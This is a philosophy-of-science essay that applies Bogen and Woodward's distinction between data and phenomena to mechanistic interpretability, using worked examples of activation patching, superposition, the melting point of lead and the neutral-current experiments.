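# Data and phenomena in AI interpretability: Bogen and Woodward's distinction applied to activations, features and circuits

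## Theory-laden observation and the inside of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that learned its task by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, so no programmer wrote down how it works. Researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output, alter some of them, and measure the effect. From these experiments they conclude that the network contains, for example, a curve detector or a mechanism for working out which person a sentence is about.

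Philosophers of science have argued for more than sixty years about whether any evidence can be independent of the theories scientists use it to test. In 1988, the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data, the local records an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable effects scientists infer from those records. They had in mind cases like the melting point of lead. Applying their distinction to neural networks requires a separate argument, which has to begin with the older question of whether observation depends on theory.

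### The worry about observation

In the first half of the twentieth century, the logical empiricists, a school of philosophers, hoped to explain the authority of science by basing it on observation that did not depend on theory. An observation is theory-neutral in the strict sense if neither making it nor reporting it depends on any theoretical assumption, and in a weaker sense if neither depends on the theories under test. Carl Hempel, a leading member of the school, proposed that observation reports should describe facts that anyone present could check, such as the pointer of an instrument coinciding with a mark on a dial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts that the school's motives were partly political. It appealed to evidence that is the same for everybody in order to answer the Nazi idea that Jews and Aryans think in fundamentally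 different ways and that Einstein's physics was therefore unfit for German students.

In *Patterns of Discovery* (first published in 1958), Hanson (1965) argues against the idea that observers with different theories start from the same observations. He imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn from a hill. The same light reaches both men's eyes and forms the same image. Tycho, who believes the earth stands still, sees the sun start to cross the sky, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun.

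Hanson rejects the obvious explanation that Kepler and Tycho both see one bright disc and then interpret it differently. When a line drawing of a cube flips, so that a viewer who saw it from below now sees it from above, the lines stay the same and the viewer sees the change without separately interpreting them. The flip changes how the lines appear to be organized, and what a person knows affects that organization. In this sense seeing is "theory-laden". Hanson does grant that Kepler and Tycho are looking at the same object, since otherwise they would have nothing to disagree about.

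In another of Hanson's cases, two microbiologists look at a stained cell. One sees a Golgi body, which is an organ of the cell, and the other sees a clot caused by bad staining. The first asks why this one technique should produce false organs when biologists accept what fixing and staining show everywhere else. Looking longer will not settle the disagreement, because it is about how far to trust the way the cell was prepared.

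Thomas Kuhn extended the worry from perception to measurement. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, the tenth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he compares Galileo with a follower of Aristotle, both watching a stone swing on a chain. The Aristotelian sees a body struggling to fall, and would measure the stone's weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a pendulum and measured its weight, its radius, the angle of its swing and the time per swing. Nobody could have derived Galileo's laws from the Aristotelian's measurements. Kuhn concludes that measurements are "paradigm-determined", a paradigm being the body of theory, method and model results that a scientific community shares. Attempts to build a neutral language of observation seemed hopeless to him.

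If observation always depends on theory in this way, a change of theory invalidates the old evidence, and scientists cannot use observations to choose between the old theory and the new. There are reasons to doubt that it always does. Kuhn admits that the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones, so half of the comparison is conjecture. He also says that most of the instruments and much of the language survive a revolution. The documented cases give more reason to think that observations can survive too. Joseph Priestley thought that burning releases a substance, phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to think that it takes up oxygen. Priestley had taught Lavoisier a test in which the water level in a tube shows the quality of a gas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier went on reporting the same levels as Priestley after giving up phlogiston, and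 they disagreed only about what the levels measured.

Instrument readings also depend on theory, even when nobody disputes them. A thermometer reading is evidence that a patient has a fever only if certain claims about mercury, glass and heat are true, whether or not the nurse has ever considered them.

### Why activations looked like neutral ground

A neural network seems to be an ideal place to avoid the theory-ladenness of observation, because it runs on a computer and a researcher can read every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that in this field "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a degree of access and control that biology cannot offer. Two researchers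 with opposite views of how a network works can feed it the same sentence and get the same numbers, apart from rounding differences, so these observations are about as public as Hempel's example of a pointer on a dial.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the hope that, with enough of these numbers, researchers could interpret the data without theory. They call this hope the Theory-Free Ideal, a term they take from the philosopher Mel Andrews. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the numbers are.

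Most current language models are transformers, which take in text and score every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a forward pass, a single run from input to output, as a set of parallel streams, one for each token. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. This list starts the token's residual stream, which every later step reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through a series of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word can give each earlier word a weight and bring forward a mixture of what their streams contain. The multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. After the final layer,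 the network converts the stream at the last position into logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The network's activations are the numbers it computes during a forward pass. They change with the input, unlike its weights, which it learned in training and which stay the same from one input to the next. An activation record is a stored set of activations for chosen inputs, with each entry identified by its input, layer, component and position. Such records get large quickly. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. The unfinished sentence "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" comes to eleven tokens if each word and the comma count as one. Saving only the state of the stream after each layer for this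 sentence gives 12 × 11 × 768 = 101,376 numbers.

No entry is labeled with its function. Interpretability researchers have to pick the sentences, decide which components to save and choose what to compare with what. They are in much the same position as Galileo and the Aristotelian, who each had to decide whether to measure the angle of the swinging stone.

### A patching run

To find out which of these numbers matter, researchers interfere with them. The most common way is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a different input. In the example the network ought to continue with "Anna", since Tom is the one handing over the keys. A convenient measure of how firmly it does so is the logit difference, the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". Because of how logits become probabilities, a difference of *d* means that the network makes "Anna" *e*<sup>*d*</sup>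 times as probable as "Tom". A difference of 3 is odds of about 20 to 1. With invented figures, a patching run goes like this:

1. Run the clean sentence and note the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.
2. Run an altered sentence, "When Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to", and store the activations. The right answer is now "Tom", and the difference comes out at −3.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, say a single attention head at the last word, overwrite its output with the stored value from step 2. Let everything after that point proceed as usual. The difference is now 1.

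The swap lowered the right answer's score by two points, and that drop is the head's importance score for this pair of sentences. The two sentences have the same length and differ in one word, so the swapped value differs from the original only because of who hands over the keys. A large drop is therefore some evidence that the head carried this information and that the network used it. A researcher would then repeat the third step for every other head.

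Millière and Buckner describe the same procedure in the opposite direction. Their original input asks for the capital of France, and their altered input asks for the capital of Germany. They patch an activation from the original run into the altered run to see whether this restores the answer "Paris". The two directions can give different results. Damage to the original run shows that the network's answer depended on the component, whereas recovery in the altered run shows that the component's value was enough, in that setting, to restore the answer.

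An experimenter could also alter the sentence by putting in a third name, or scramble the activations with random noise, and could track the probability of "Anna" instead of the logit difference. In work by Zhang and Nanda, patching results changed with the way the experimenter corrupted the input and with the measure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and conclude that measurements in this field, as in other sciences, "are not neutral".

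This complaint is milder than Hanson's. Anyone who repeats the run with the same settings will see the same number, whatever they believe about networks. Theory influences which contrast and measure researchers choose before the run, and what they take a two-point drop to be evidence for afterwards.

### Features, circuits and two general theories

Researchers mostly want to find features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction, that stands for something and that the network uses. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, or individual unit, in a layer, and the weighted sum of the neurons' activations measures how strongly the feature is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers also use "feature" for what the pattern inside the network responds to, such as a curve in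 the input picture.

The first of the field's general theories is that networks represent concepts as directions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of it in *Zoom In*, as an openly speculative claim, after long study of an image classification network. Some of the network's neurons responded to curves at one particular angle, as one would expect if each neuron had its own concept, but another responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

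Neurons of that kind led to the second theory, superposition, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A layer with two neurons shows how this could work. Its activations are points on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can share it if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and each of the others reads −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. When two are present, each of them reads 0.5, which is weaker but still correctly shows that they are present. When all three are present, their contributions cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. It works far better in large layers, because a space of *n* dimensions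 has room for only *n* directions at right angles but, as Olah and colleagues note, exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

If both theories are true, studying neurons one by one will mislead researchers, and they need a way to recover the overlapping directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. They hope each direction will turn out to be one feature. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, anyone who uses the tool has already accepted that features are directions and that few are active at a time. The autoencoder will produce a list of directions whether or not the original network computes with them.

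A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a task. In a graph of the network, with heads or neurons as points and the flow of information as lines, a circuit is a part of the graph. Hu and colleagues cite a well-known example from Wang and colleagues, a group of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause, as the sentence about Anna's keys requires. Researchers test a proposed circuit largely by patching, so the evidence for it depends on choices of contrast and measure like those above.

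None of this theory is settled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science" and lists formalizing its core assumptions as work to be done. In 2020 Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's account of fields without a paradigm uncomfortably familiar, since interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Researchers have already shifted their attention from single neurons to directions, and their focus could well change again.

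Observation inside a neural network therefore cannot be neutral in the strict sense, however exact the readings. That leaves the weaker sense, and the value of the evidence depends on whether findings can be stable when every step that produces them uses some theory. Suppose researchers gave up the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Anyone who repeated the patching run would still find the drop from 3 to 1. It is much less clear whether researchers would still accept the circuit they had inferred from many such runs, or a feature they had found with a sparse autoencoder.

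## Data and phenomena in Bogen and Woodward

Hanson and Kuhn attacked the logical empiricists but shared their assumption that scientific theories are meant to predict and explain what scientists observe. If observation also depends on theory, then theories help shape the facts that are supposed to test them. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) reject the shared assumption. They argue that mature theories explain things that scientists infer from their observations and mostly cannot perceive, although a few sciences, such as early astronomy, began by explaining what people saw.

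### Three terms

Woodward (2011) defines data as "public records produced by measurement and experiment" that serve as evidence for phenomena, as quoted in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025). His earlier paper, *Data and Phenomena* (1989), describes data roughly as whatever registers on a recording device in a form that people can perceive and others can inspect. Thermometer readings, photographs, reaction times and test scores are examples.

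Phenomena are, in Woodward's words, "relatively stable and general features of the world" that a general theory might explain or predict. Examples include the melting point of lead and the recency effect in human memory, which is people's tendency to recall the last items on a list better than those in the middle. Bogen and Woodward allow phenomena to be objects, events, processes or states, but they insist that phenomena belong to the world and not merely to the way people talk about it.

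Theories, such as classical mechanics or general relativity, are general accounts that explain phenomena. Data are evidence for claims about phenomena, and facts about phenomena are evidence for theories.

Woodward points out that mistakes about data are usually simple, such as misreading a dial, swapping two digits while copying a number, or making the number up. A scientist can avoid all of these and still be wrong about the phenomenon, because something other than the phenomenon produced the readings or because the statistical analysis was flawed.

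### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as an example of a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward describe the standard method for finding this out. An experimenter puts finely powdered lead into a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, heats the tube and takes a reading when the lead changes colour. There is always a small gap between the lead and the sensor, so the two are never at exactly the same temperature. The experimenter also can't be sure of catching the exact moment when melting begins. Repeated readings differ slightly even with good equipment and a single sample.

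Suppose eight readings are 327.4, 327.9, 327.3, 327.7, 327.0, 327.6, 327.4 and 327.7 degrees. Their mean is 327.5. Whether the mean is a good estimate of the melting point depends on what caused the scatter. Bogen and Woodward list the usual assumptions: many small disturbances affect each reading, act independently, are about equal in size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. Under these assumptions, the readings will roughly follow a normal distribution centred on the true melting point.

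The standard error measures how far the mean is likely to be from that centre. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Subtract the mean from each reading and square the result. The eight squares add up to 0.56.
2. Divide by one less than the number of readings. This gives the variance, 0.56 / 7 = 0.08.
3. Divide the variance by the number of readings and take the square root: √(0.08 / 8) = 0.1.

The experimenter therefore reports that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees. None of the eight readings was 327.5, and five fall outside 327.4 to 327.6. The "± 0.1" is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. If the experimenter repeated the whole series many times, a range calculated this way would contain the true melting point in about two series out of three. The standard error differs from the spread of the readings. If the experimenter took 32 readings of the same quality,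 they would be as scattered as before, but the standard error would fall by half. The experimenter infers the melting point from the readings rather than observing it.

The assumptions about error matter here. If an experimenter is always slow to notice the colour change while the tube keeps heating, every temperature reading will be too high. The errors will then not cancel out, and taking more readings will not help.

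A theory of the structure of lead might explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but it could not explain why the fifth reading was 327.0, because that reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and the way the experimenter read it. Experimenters can estimate the melting point without explaining that reading.

Bogen and Woodward see no use in calling the mean a theory-laden observation, as a follower of Hanson could, though they do not deny that people may talk this way. An experimenter wants to know when a mean is a good estimate and how large the error is likely to be. These are questions for statistics and experimental design, and settling philosophical disputes about what people really see would not answer them.

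This is a good answer to Hanson, who was writing about perception. It is a less complete answer to Kuhn, because averaging the readings already assumes that there is one temperature to find. Paraffin wax has no single melting point, as Apel (2011) mentions in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, but eight readings from a lump of it would still have a mean and a standard error.

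### Neutral currents

Bogen and Woodward's main case from physics is quite different from the example of lead, in which scientists get from data to the phenomenon by averaging. It concerns the weak force, one of the four fundamental forces of nature. According to the leading account in the 1960s, only charged particles carried this force. A neutrino, which has no charge, would turn into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, when it interacted with a proton or neutron through the weak force. The later theory of Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which unified the weak force with electromagnetism, predicted a second kind of event, in which a neutral particle carries the force and the neutrino remains a neutrino. Physicists call these interactions weak neutral currents. The theory also predicted how often they should happen compared with the charged kind.

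Two groups of physicists detected neutral currents in 1973. The group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, fired a beam of neutrinos into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails. Neutrinos leave no trail, but when one hits a particle, the fragments of that particle make a short burst of tracks. If the neutrino turns into a muon, the photograph also shows a long straight track. A burst with no muon track was therefore the sign of a neutral current.

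The group took about 290,000 photographs and interpreted roughly 100 of them as evidence of neutral currents. The American group, at the National Accelerator Laboratory (NAL), used electronic detectors instead of a bubble chamber. Its data were records of electrical discharges in these detectors, and in the crucial run the group interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence of neutral currents.

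These proportions differ by a factor of about seventy, but they depend on each experiment's equipment and on what triggers it to record, so the difference doesn't show that the two groups disagreed about nature. By contrast, the ratio of neutral to charged interactions, which the Weinberg–Salam theory predicts, is a fact about the weak force. To draw a conclusion about that force from the photographs, the CERN physicists had to find the relevant hundred, fit possible particle paths to the tracks, and show that stray neutrons, which can also cause a burst without a muon, could not account for all hundred.

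Bogen and Woodward anticipate the objection that the physicists did observe neutral currents, with the help of a great deal of theory. Phenomena would then be only the more theory-laden part of what scientists observe. Bogen and Woodward answer with an experiment on neutrinos from the sun. Physicists buried a vat of cleaning fluid a mile underground, where some of the neutrinos turned chlorine in the fluid into radioactive argon. The physicists flushed out the argon with helium and measured its radiation with Geiger counters, which produced flashes on a screen. The neutrinos helped to cause the flashes, but a physicist who looks at the screen sees only the flashes. Bogen and Woodward add that seeing an effect does not amount to seeing its cause, just as looking at a person does not amount to seeing that person's grandfather.

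If Bogen and Woodward are right, Hanson's argument about seeing applies directly to the flashes and the photographs but not to the phenomena. Theory could still affect the phenomena through the reasoning from the flashes to the neutrinos.

### How to tell a phenomenon from data

Bogen and Woodward call data "idiosyncratic", meaning that they depend on the peculiarities of the experiment that produced them. The CERN photographs depended on the neutrino beam, the shielding, the chamber's size and liquid, the timing of the camera and how the film was developed. Such photographs exist only where someone has built the equipment to produce them, whereas neutral currents occur wherever neutrinos strike protons and neutrons, at a small but calculable rate.

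Scientists put up with all these causes because their data have to be visible, easy to classify and plentiful enough for statistics. Most neutrinos pass straight through the earth, so getting even one to leave a visible trace takes a long chain of events. Some of the physicists at first preferred to look for neutrinos scattering off electrons, a simple process they understood well. But this happens so rarely that they would have had too little data, so they chose the messier collisions with protons and neutrons instead.

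Psychology has the same problem. Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber both wanted to know what the frontal lobes do. Milner studied patients who had lost tissue in surgery, and Teuber studied patients with gunshot wounds. Their data were surgeons' drawings, skull X-rays, and scores on tasks such as sorting cards. The drawings depended on what the surgeons remembered, and the scores depended partly on how cooperative the patients were. Milner concluded that frontal damage makes it hard to give up a strategy that is not working, while Teuber concluded that it disturbs the coordination of movement with the senses. Whichever of them was right, the impairment should also appear in other tests and in the patients' everyday lives.

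A phenomenon recurs in many settings. It results from a fairly small number of causes, which can occur together in different places, and different procedures can detect it even when they produce quite different data. Neutral currents, for example, were detected with both bubble chambers and electronic detectors, which have little in common. Bogen and Woodward warn that if an alleged phenomenon is "detectable only from one very specialized body of data", or if its characteristics change greatly with the details of the procedure, scientists will suspect that it is an artifact. That suspicion may be wrong, since a real effect may have only one known method of detection for years.

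Woodward adds that a real phenomenon should become easier to detect as the method improves. Alleged parapsychological effects, such as telepathy, have instead tended to fade as experimenters tightened their controls. Woodward also uses the distinction to explain replication. Scientists seldom copy an experiment exactly. More often they design a better one, which produces different data, but they count it as a replication because it detects the same phenomenon.

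Bogen and Woodward accept that there will be borderline cases. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whose notion of a phenomenon is otherwise close to theirs, thought that physicists manufacture most of their phenomena in the laboratory. Bogen and Woodward agree about some of the effects seen in particle accelerators, but think the claim is generally truer of data than of phenomena.

### What theories explain

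Bogen and Woodward claim that theories do not explain data, but they agree that a neutral current helps, in one sense, to explain the photograph it left behind. Attributing the photograph to a neutral current gives a singular causal explanation, which names something that helped to bring about a particular outcome and can leave out all the other causes.

Bogen and Woodward expect more from a scientific theory, which should provide systematic explanations that show in detail how the thing to be explained depends on the factors that explain it. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann gave such an explanation when they derived an approximation to the gas laws from assumptions about the speeds of molecules and the laws of their motion. Saying only that gases obey the gas laws because of the way their molecules interact is true but not enough. Not every science has equations for this. In Woodward's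 example from biology, sickle-cell disease, scientists can trace how a change in the structure of haemoglobin changes the amount of oxygen that blood can carry.

Systematic explanations should also unify many different facts by explaining them with a few principles. In the nineteenth century, physicists who treated light as a wave could explain reflection, refraction, diffraction and polarization from the same small set of assumptions.

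Data are poor candidates for explanation on both counts. To explain why the fifth reading was 327.0, a scientist would have to account for the particular thermometer, the sample of lead and the observer's attention at that moment. The sixth reading would need a different explanation. Likewise, an explanation of the CERN photographs would do little to explain the discharge records at NAL, although both are evidence for the same phenomenon. Knowing all the relevant laws might not help either, because physicists often cannot calculate what happens when many processes interact. They explain phenomena instead, which avoids the need for thousands of unrelated explanations.

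The line between the two kinds of explanation may not be so sharp. Apel imagines a series of measurements of lead's melting point with a mean of 326.43 degrees. That lead melts at about 327 degrees is a fair, though not deep, explanation of why the mean was not 370. If lead had been like paraffin, the readings would have been different. This comes close to the singular causal explanations that Bogen and Woodward already allow, so it does little to undermine their view. Norelli and colleagues go further and argue that machine-learning models can predict data directly, with no phenomenon in between.

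### Sample and population

Glymour (2000), in *Data And Phenomena*, argues that the distinction between data and phenomena is unnecessary. Statisticians already distinguish a sample, the cases that someone has measured, from the population, all the cases that the sample is meant to represent. Norelli and colleagues set out his argument as a dilemma about statistical inference. If data and phenomena correspond to sample and population, the distinction "simply gives a new name" to something familiar. If they do not, scientists can still reason from samples to populations without the distinction.

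Apel replies that Glymour has mistaken phenomena for patterns in data. His counterexample is the discovery of a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi, which Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced in 1995. They measured the star's radial velocity, the speed at which it moves towards or away from the earth, and found that it rises and falls in a regular cycle. The smooth wave that fits these measurements well is a pattern in the data, and Apel accepts that the star's changing velocity is a phenomenon. But the astronomers were looking for planets, and they inferred that one was pulling on the star after considering whether the star might be pulsating or have rotating spots, either of which could have produced the same wave.

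According to Apel, the planet is also a phenomenon. It is evidence for theories of how planets form, and those theories can explain it. The wave alone would be weak evidence for them, because it might have had another cause. Astronomers could also have found the planet by other methods, such as tracking the star's position or its brightness, and the patterns in their data would have looked completely different. However many velocities they measured, the pattern would still be a wave and not a planet. Apel admits that his reply works only if Bogen and Woodward are describing what scientists mean by "phenomenon". If they were inventing a technical term, Glymour could still ask what it is for.

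Glymour's objection looks stronger for the melting point of lead, where the inference is statistical, but it still faces a problem if the thermometer is faulty. Suppose the thermometer always reads two degrees too high. The eight readings would then have a mean of 329.5 and the same standard error of 0.1. They would be a fair sample of all the readings this thermometer could give, and the inference from sample to population would be sound, but lead would still melt at about 327.5. A statistician can describe this mistake as a bias in the measurement, but cannot find it by examining the sample more closely. Bogen and Woodward wanted philosophers to notice this kind of mistake.

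Glymour also argued against James McAllister, who in 1997 defined phenomena as labels that investigators apply to whichever patterns in the data they choose. If McAllister is right, phenomena are theory-laden, and so is the support they give to theories. Glymour rejects that conclusion too. The planet is a difficult case for McAllister, because whether 51 Pegasi has a companion does not depend on what investigators call the wave.

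Apel's proposal makes phenomena less secure than Bogen and Woodward's account does. The planet explains the star's changing velocity, so the ability to explain does not distinguish theories from claims about phenomena. Apel concludes that a claim about a phenomenon is a theoretical claim that scientists have good enough reasons to accept, and that they can use as evidence or try to explain. It can gain or lose this status when new data arrive or background theories change. Such a claim would then not be guaranteed to outlast a theory, and scientists would have to check in each case whether their reasons for accepting it depend on that theory.

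### Data that travel

In *On the Locality of Data and Claims about Phenomena*, Leonelli (2009) questions whether data are as tied to their origins as Bogen and Woodward suggest. She studied the databases that biologists use to share results about a few intensively studied species. Curators take data from published papers and label them with keywords for the phenomena they might bear on. They store the details of the experiment separately, including the method, the organism, the instruments and the people responsible. A biologist can then find the data and use them as evidence for a claim that their producers never considered.

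Leonelli calls a fact local if people need to know the context in which it was produced to tell which claims it could support. By this definition, data in a good database are not local when a biologist first finds them. They become local again when the biologist has to decide whether to trust them, which requires looking up how they were produced and judging the method by the standards of the biologist's own field.

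Claims about phenomena, though, can be local. Botanists use "bud" for a bump on a stem or branch, while other plant biologists use it for a structure that reproduces asexually. "Cell wall" means different things to people who study bacteria and people who study fungi, because the walls consist of different substances, so the curators had to split the term in two. Leonelli still agrees that data and claims about phenomena have different roles, but she attributes this to their form. Unlike a dot on a slide, a claim is a proposition and so can fit into a theory.

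Much of this is compatible with what Bogen and Woodward wrote. They called data idiosyncratic because of how data come about, and putting a photograph in a database doesn't change the peculiar causes that produced it. Their claim that phenomena occur in many contexts is about phenomena such as neutral currents, which do not depend on what physicists call them, and not about the sentences that describe phenomena.

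Leonelli's examples do raise a problem for the test of detection by different procedures. To apply it, scientists have to know that the procedures detected the same thing, and a shared word is poor evidence of that. Two laboratories that find a "cell wall" using different techniques may have confirmed one phenomenon or found two. Interpretability researchers run the same risk with the word "feature", whose two uses Williams and colleagues warned about.

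## Reliability, and whether establishing it requires theory

Data are reliable evidence for a phenomenon when the process that produced them makes them a good guide to whether the phenomenon is there. Bogen and Woodward argue that scientists can find out whether data are reliable without explaining them. Taking more readings will not expose a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so an experimenter needs some other reason to trust it. Bogen and Woodward themselves raise the objection that the only adequate reason would be an explanation of how each reading came about. If that were true, scientists would have very little evidence, because most data depend on too many causes to explain.

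### Neutrons in the bubble chamber

A confounder is something other than the phenomenon that can produce the same data. In the CERN experiment, the main confounder was stray neutrons, which neutrinos from the beam knocked out of the chamber and the surrounding equipment. Like a neutral current, a stray neutron can cause a burst without a muon.

The physicists knew that there were many of these neutrons but not how many. They could not calculate the number from basic physics, because that required details of the beam and the surrounding equipment that they could not measure directly. It also required a theory of the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, and nobody had one yet.

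The physicists estimated the neutron background using Monte Carlo simulations and arguments from thermodynamics. The simulations followed many imaginary particles, with what happened to each chosen at random according to assumed probabilities. Each estimate was doubtful by itself, but estimates that started from different assumptions agreed well enough to set an upper limit on the background. Many of the physicists, though not all, concluded that neutrons could not account for every candidate.

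The physicists also looked at where in the chamber the bursts occurred. Liquid stops neutrons fairly quickly, so neutrons from outside should cause most of their bursts near the walls. If, for illustration, each half metre of liquid stopped half the neutrons, only one in sixteen would get two metres in. That fraction doesn't depend on how many neutrons enter, so the physicists could use this test without knowing the size of the background. Neutrinos pass through liquid so easily that they are about as likely to hit something in the middle as at the edge. The candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber, including the centre.

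Neither method could establish that any particular photograph showed a neutral current rather than a neutron. The physicists only had to show that neutrons had not caused all of them.

The collisions between neutrinos and electrons that some physicists had wanted to study from the start had much less background. A physicist who took part recalls in CERN Courier that the group found the first such event after scanning 100,000 pictures, in which it expected fewer than 0.01 background events. If background events occur independently, the chance of seeing one or more was below 1 in 100, and the physicist was convinced. Over the next year the group scanned 14 times as much film and found only two more events. The expected background for all the film was then below 0.15 events, so the chance of background producing three or more was about 1 in 2,000. Even so, the physicist thought that three events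 could hardly establish a new process. The calculation also depends entirely on the estimate of 0.01, and an overlooked source of background would have invalidated it.

Experimenters can sometimes remove a confounder instead of estimating it. Cosmic rays can produce the same radioactive argon as neutrinos from the sun, so the physicists buried their vat of cleaning fluid a mile underground, where the rock stopped most of the rays. At the surface, the number of cosmic rays would have made it practically impossible to correct for them by calculation, even for someone who understood them in principle.

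Mayo (1994) considers this kind of work typical of experimentation. She quotes the historian Peter Galison, who studied the neutral-current experiments and found that experimenters care less about changes in world view than about local ways of measuring backgrounds and correcting errors.

### Testing observers and instruments

In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's group in Vienna disagreed about whether carbon and similar elements give off protons when alpha particles (helium nuclei) strike them. Both groups relied on people who used a microscope to count the tiny flashes that particles made on a screen. The Cambridge group tested the observers, and those from Vienna kept reporting flashes supposedly typical of protons while a shield completely covered the supposed source. Even trained observers could not reliably tell proton flashes from alpha-particle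 flashes.

To draw this conclusion, the Cambridge group only had to assume that the shield worked. They did not need a theory of human vision or an explanation of why the Vienna observers went wrong. Ian Hacking makes a similar point about microscopes, which biologists used successfully before anyone understood how they form an image.

Another check is calibration, which Bogen and Woodward take from the philosopher Allan Franklin. Experimenters test their apparatus on something whose value they already know. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees in melting ice and 102 in boiling water probably reads two degrees too high everywhere, and its owner can correct for that without knowing what is wrong with it. But calibration only covers the cases that experimenters try. A thermometer that is right at 0 and 100 degrees could still be wrong at 327, where lead melts, so using it to measure lead's melting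 point assumes that it is accurate there too.

Scientists also have to separate useful records from useless ones, as the CERN group did with its photographs. This is called data reduction. Laboratories often gave the first search to people with little training in physics, and they increasingly used computer programs to fit particle paths. Bogen and Woodward point out that neither the searching nor the fitting required an understanding of the theory of the particles or of how the chamber worked.

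The first electron event seems to complicate this. According to CERN Courier, the person who scanned the photograph recorded it as a muon and a gamma ray. Franz-Josef Hasert, a graduate student, realized that it must be something else, and Helmut Faissner, a professor, recognized it at once. Their knowledge of physics corrected a mistake made in routine scanning. The tracks had not changed, and anybody could check them. But if physicists had re-examined only the photographs that might support the new theory, they would have biased the count.

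### Why critics of parapsychology need no rival explanation

Parapsychologists have collected a lot of data that they regard as evidence for telepathy and telekinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Their critics object that the experiments did not rule out fraud or unconscious cues, that the randomization was poor and that the statistics were faulty. The critics usually cannot show that anyone cheated.

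Suppose a subject guesses which of five symbols is on a hidden card and is right 30 percent of the time, when chance would give 20 percent. If the experimenter could see the cards, the subject may have picked up cues from the experimenter's face. To challenge the result, a critic need only show that such cues could have produced it and that the experimenter did nothing to prevent them.

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that critics treat parapsychologists unfairly, because parapsychologists offer a single explanation of their data, while the critics offer a mix of fraud, cues and chance, often with no independent evidence for any of them. Bogen and Woodward reply that only phenomena require a unified explanation, and that Pinch's defence would be a good one if science aimed to explain data. On their view, there is no phenomenon to explain until reliable experiments show that telepathy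 occurs.

The critics of parapsychology named particular faults that an experimenter could correct, so the reply doesn't let people dismiss any result they dislike just by saying that something might have gone wrong. The CERN physicists faced the same kind of objection, that neutrons might have caused the bursts, and they answered it.

Bogen and Woodward accept that the photographs are evidence for neutral currents only if neutral currents helped to cause at least some of them. They reject the stronger idea that a hypothesis's explanatory power alone made these data good evidence for it. A causal link between the phenomenon and the data is not enough either to make the data good evidence, since a specimen helps to cause its image in a microscope even when the image is badly distorted.

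### The argument for a stable evidential base

Theories about basic mechanisms have often changed dramatically. Bogen and Woodward argue that if scientists could trust data only when they had the correct explanation of them, each such change would have destroyed much of the accepted evidence, and this has seldom happened. Their case can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Theories answer to phenomena, not to records.
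2. A claim about a phenomenon is warranted when reliable data support it.
3. Scientists can check reliability without assuming the theory under test.
4. The results of such checks mostly survive changes of explanatory theory.

If all four are true, a field can have a stable body of accepted findings to test its theories against, even if no observation is theory-neutral.

Under Premise 2, a warranted claim can still be false. In 1883, the physicist Heinrich Hertz tried to bend cathode rays with an electric field and failed, because the rays ionized gas left in the tube and the ions cancelled the field. J. J. Thomson succeeded fourteen years later and concluded that the rays consist of charged particles. Replication protects against accidental errors, but it can't reveal a fault that every repetition shares. Schindler points out in *Theory-laden experimentation* that until physicists knew about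 the ions, anyone could have repeated Hertz's experiment indefinitely and obtained the same misleading result.

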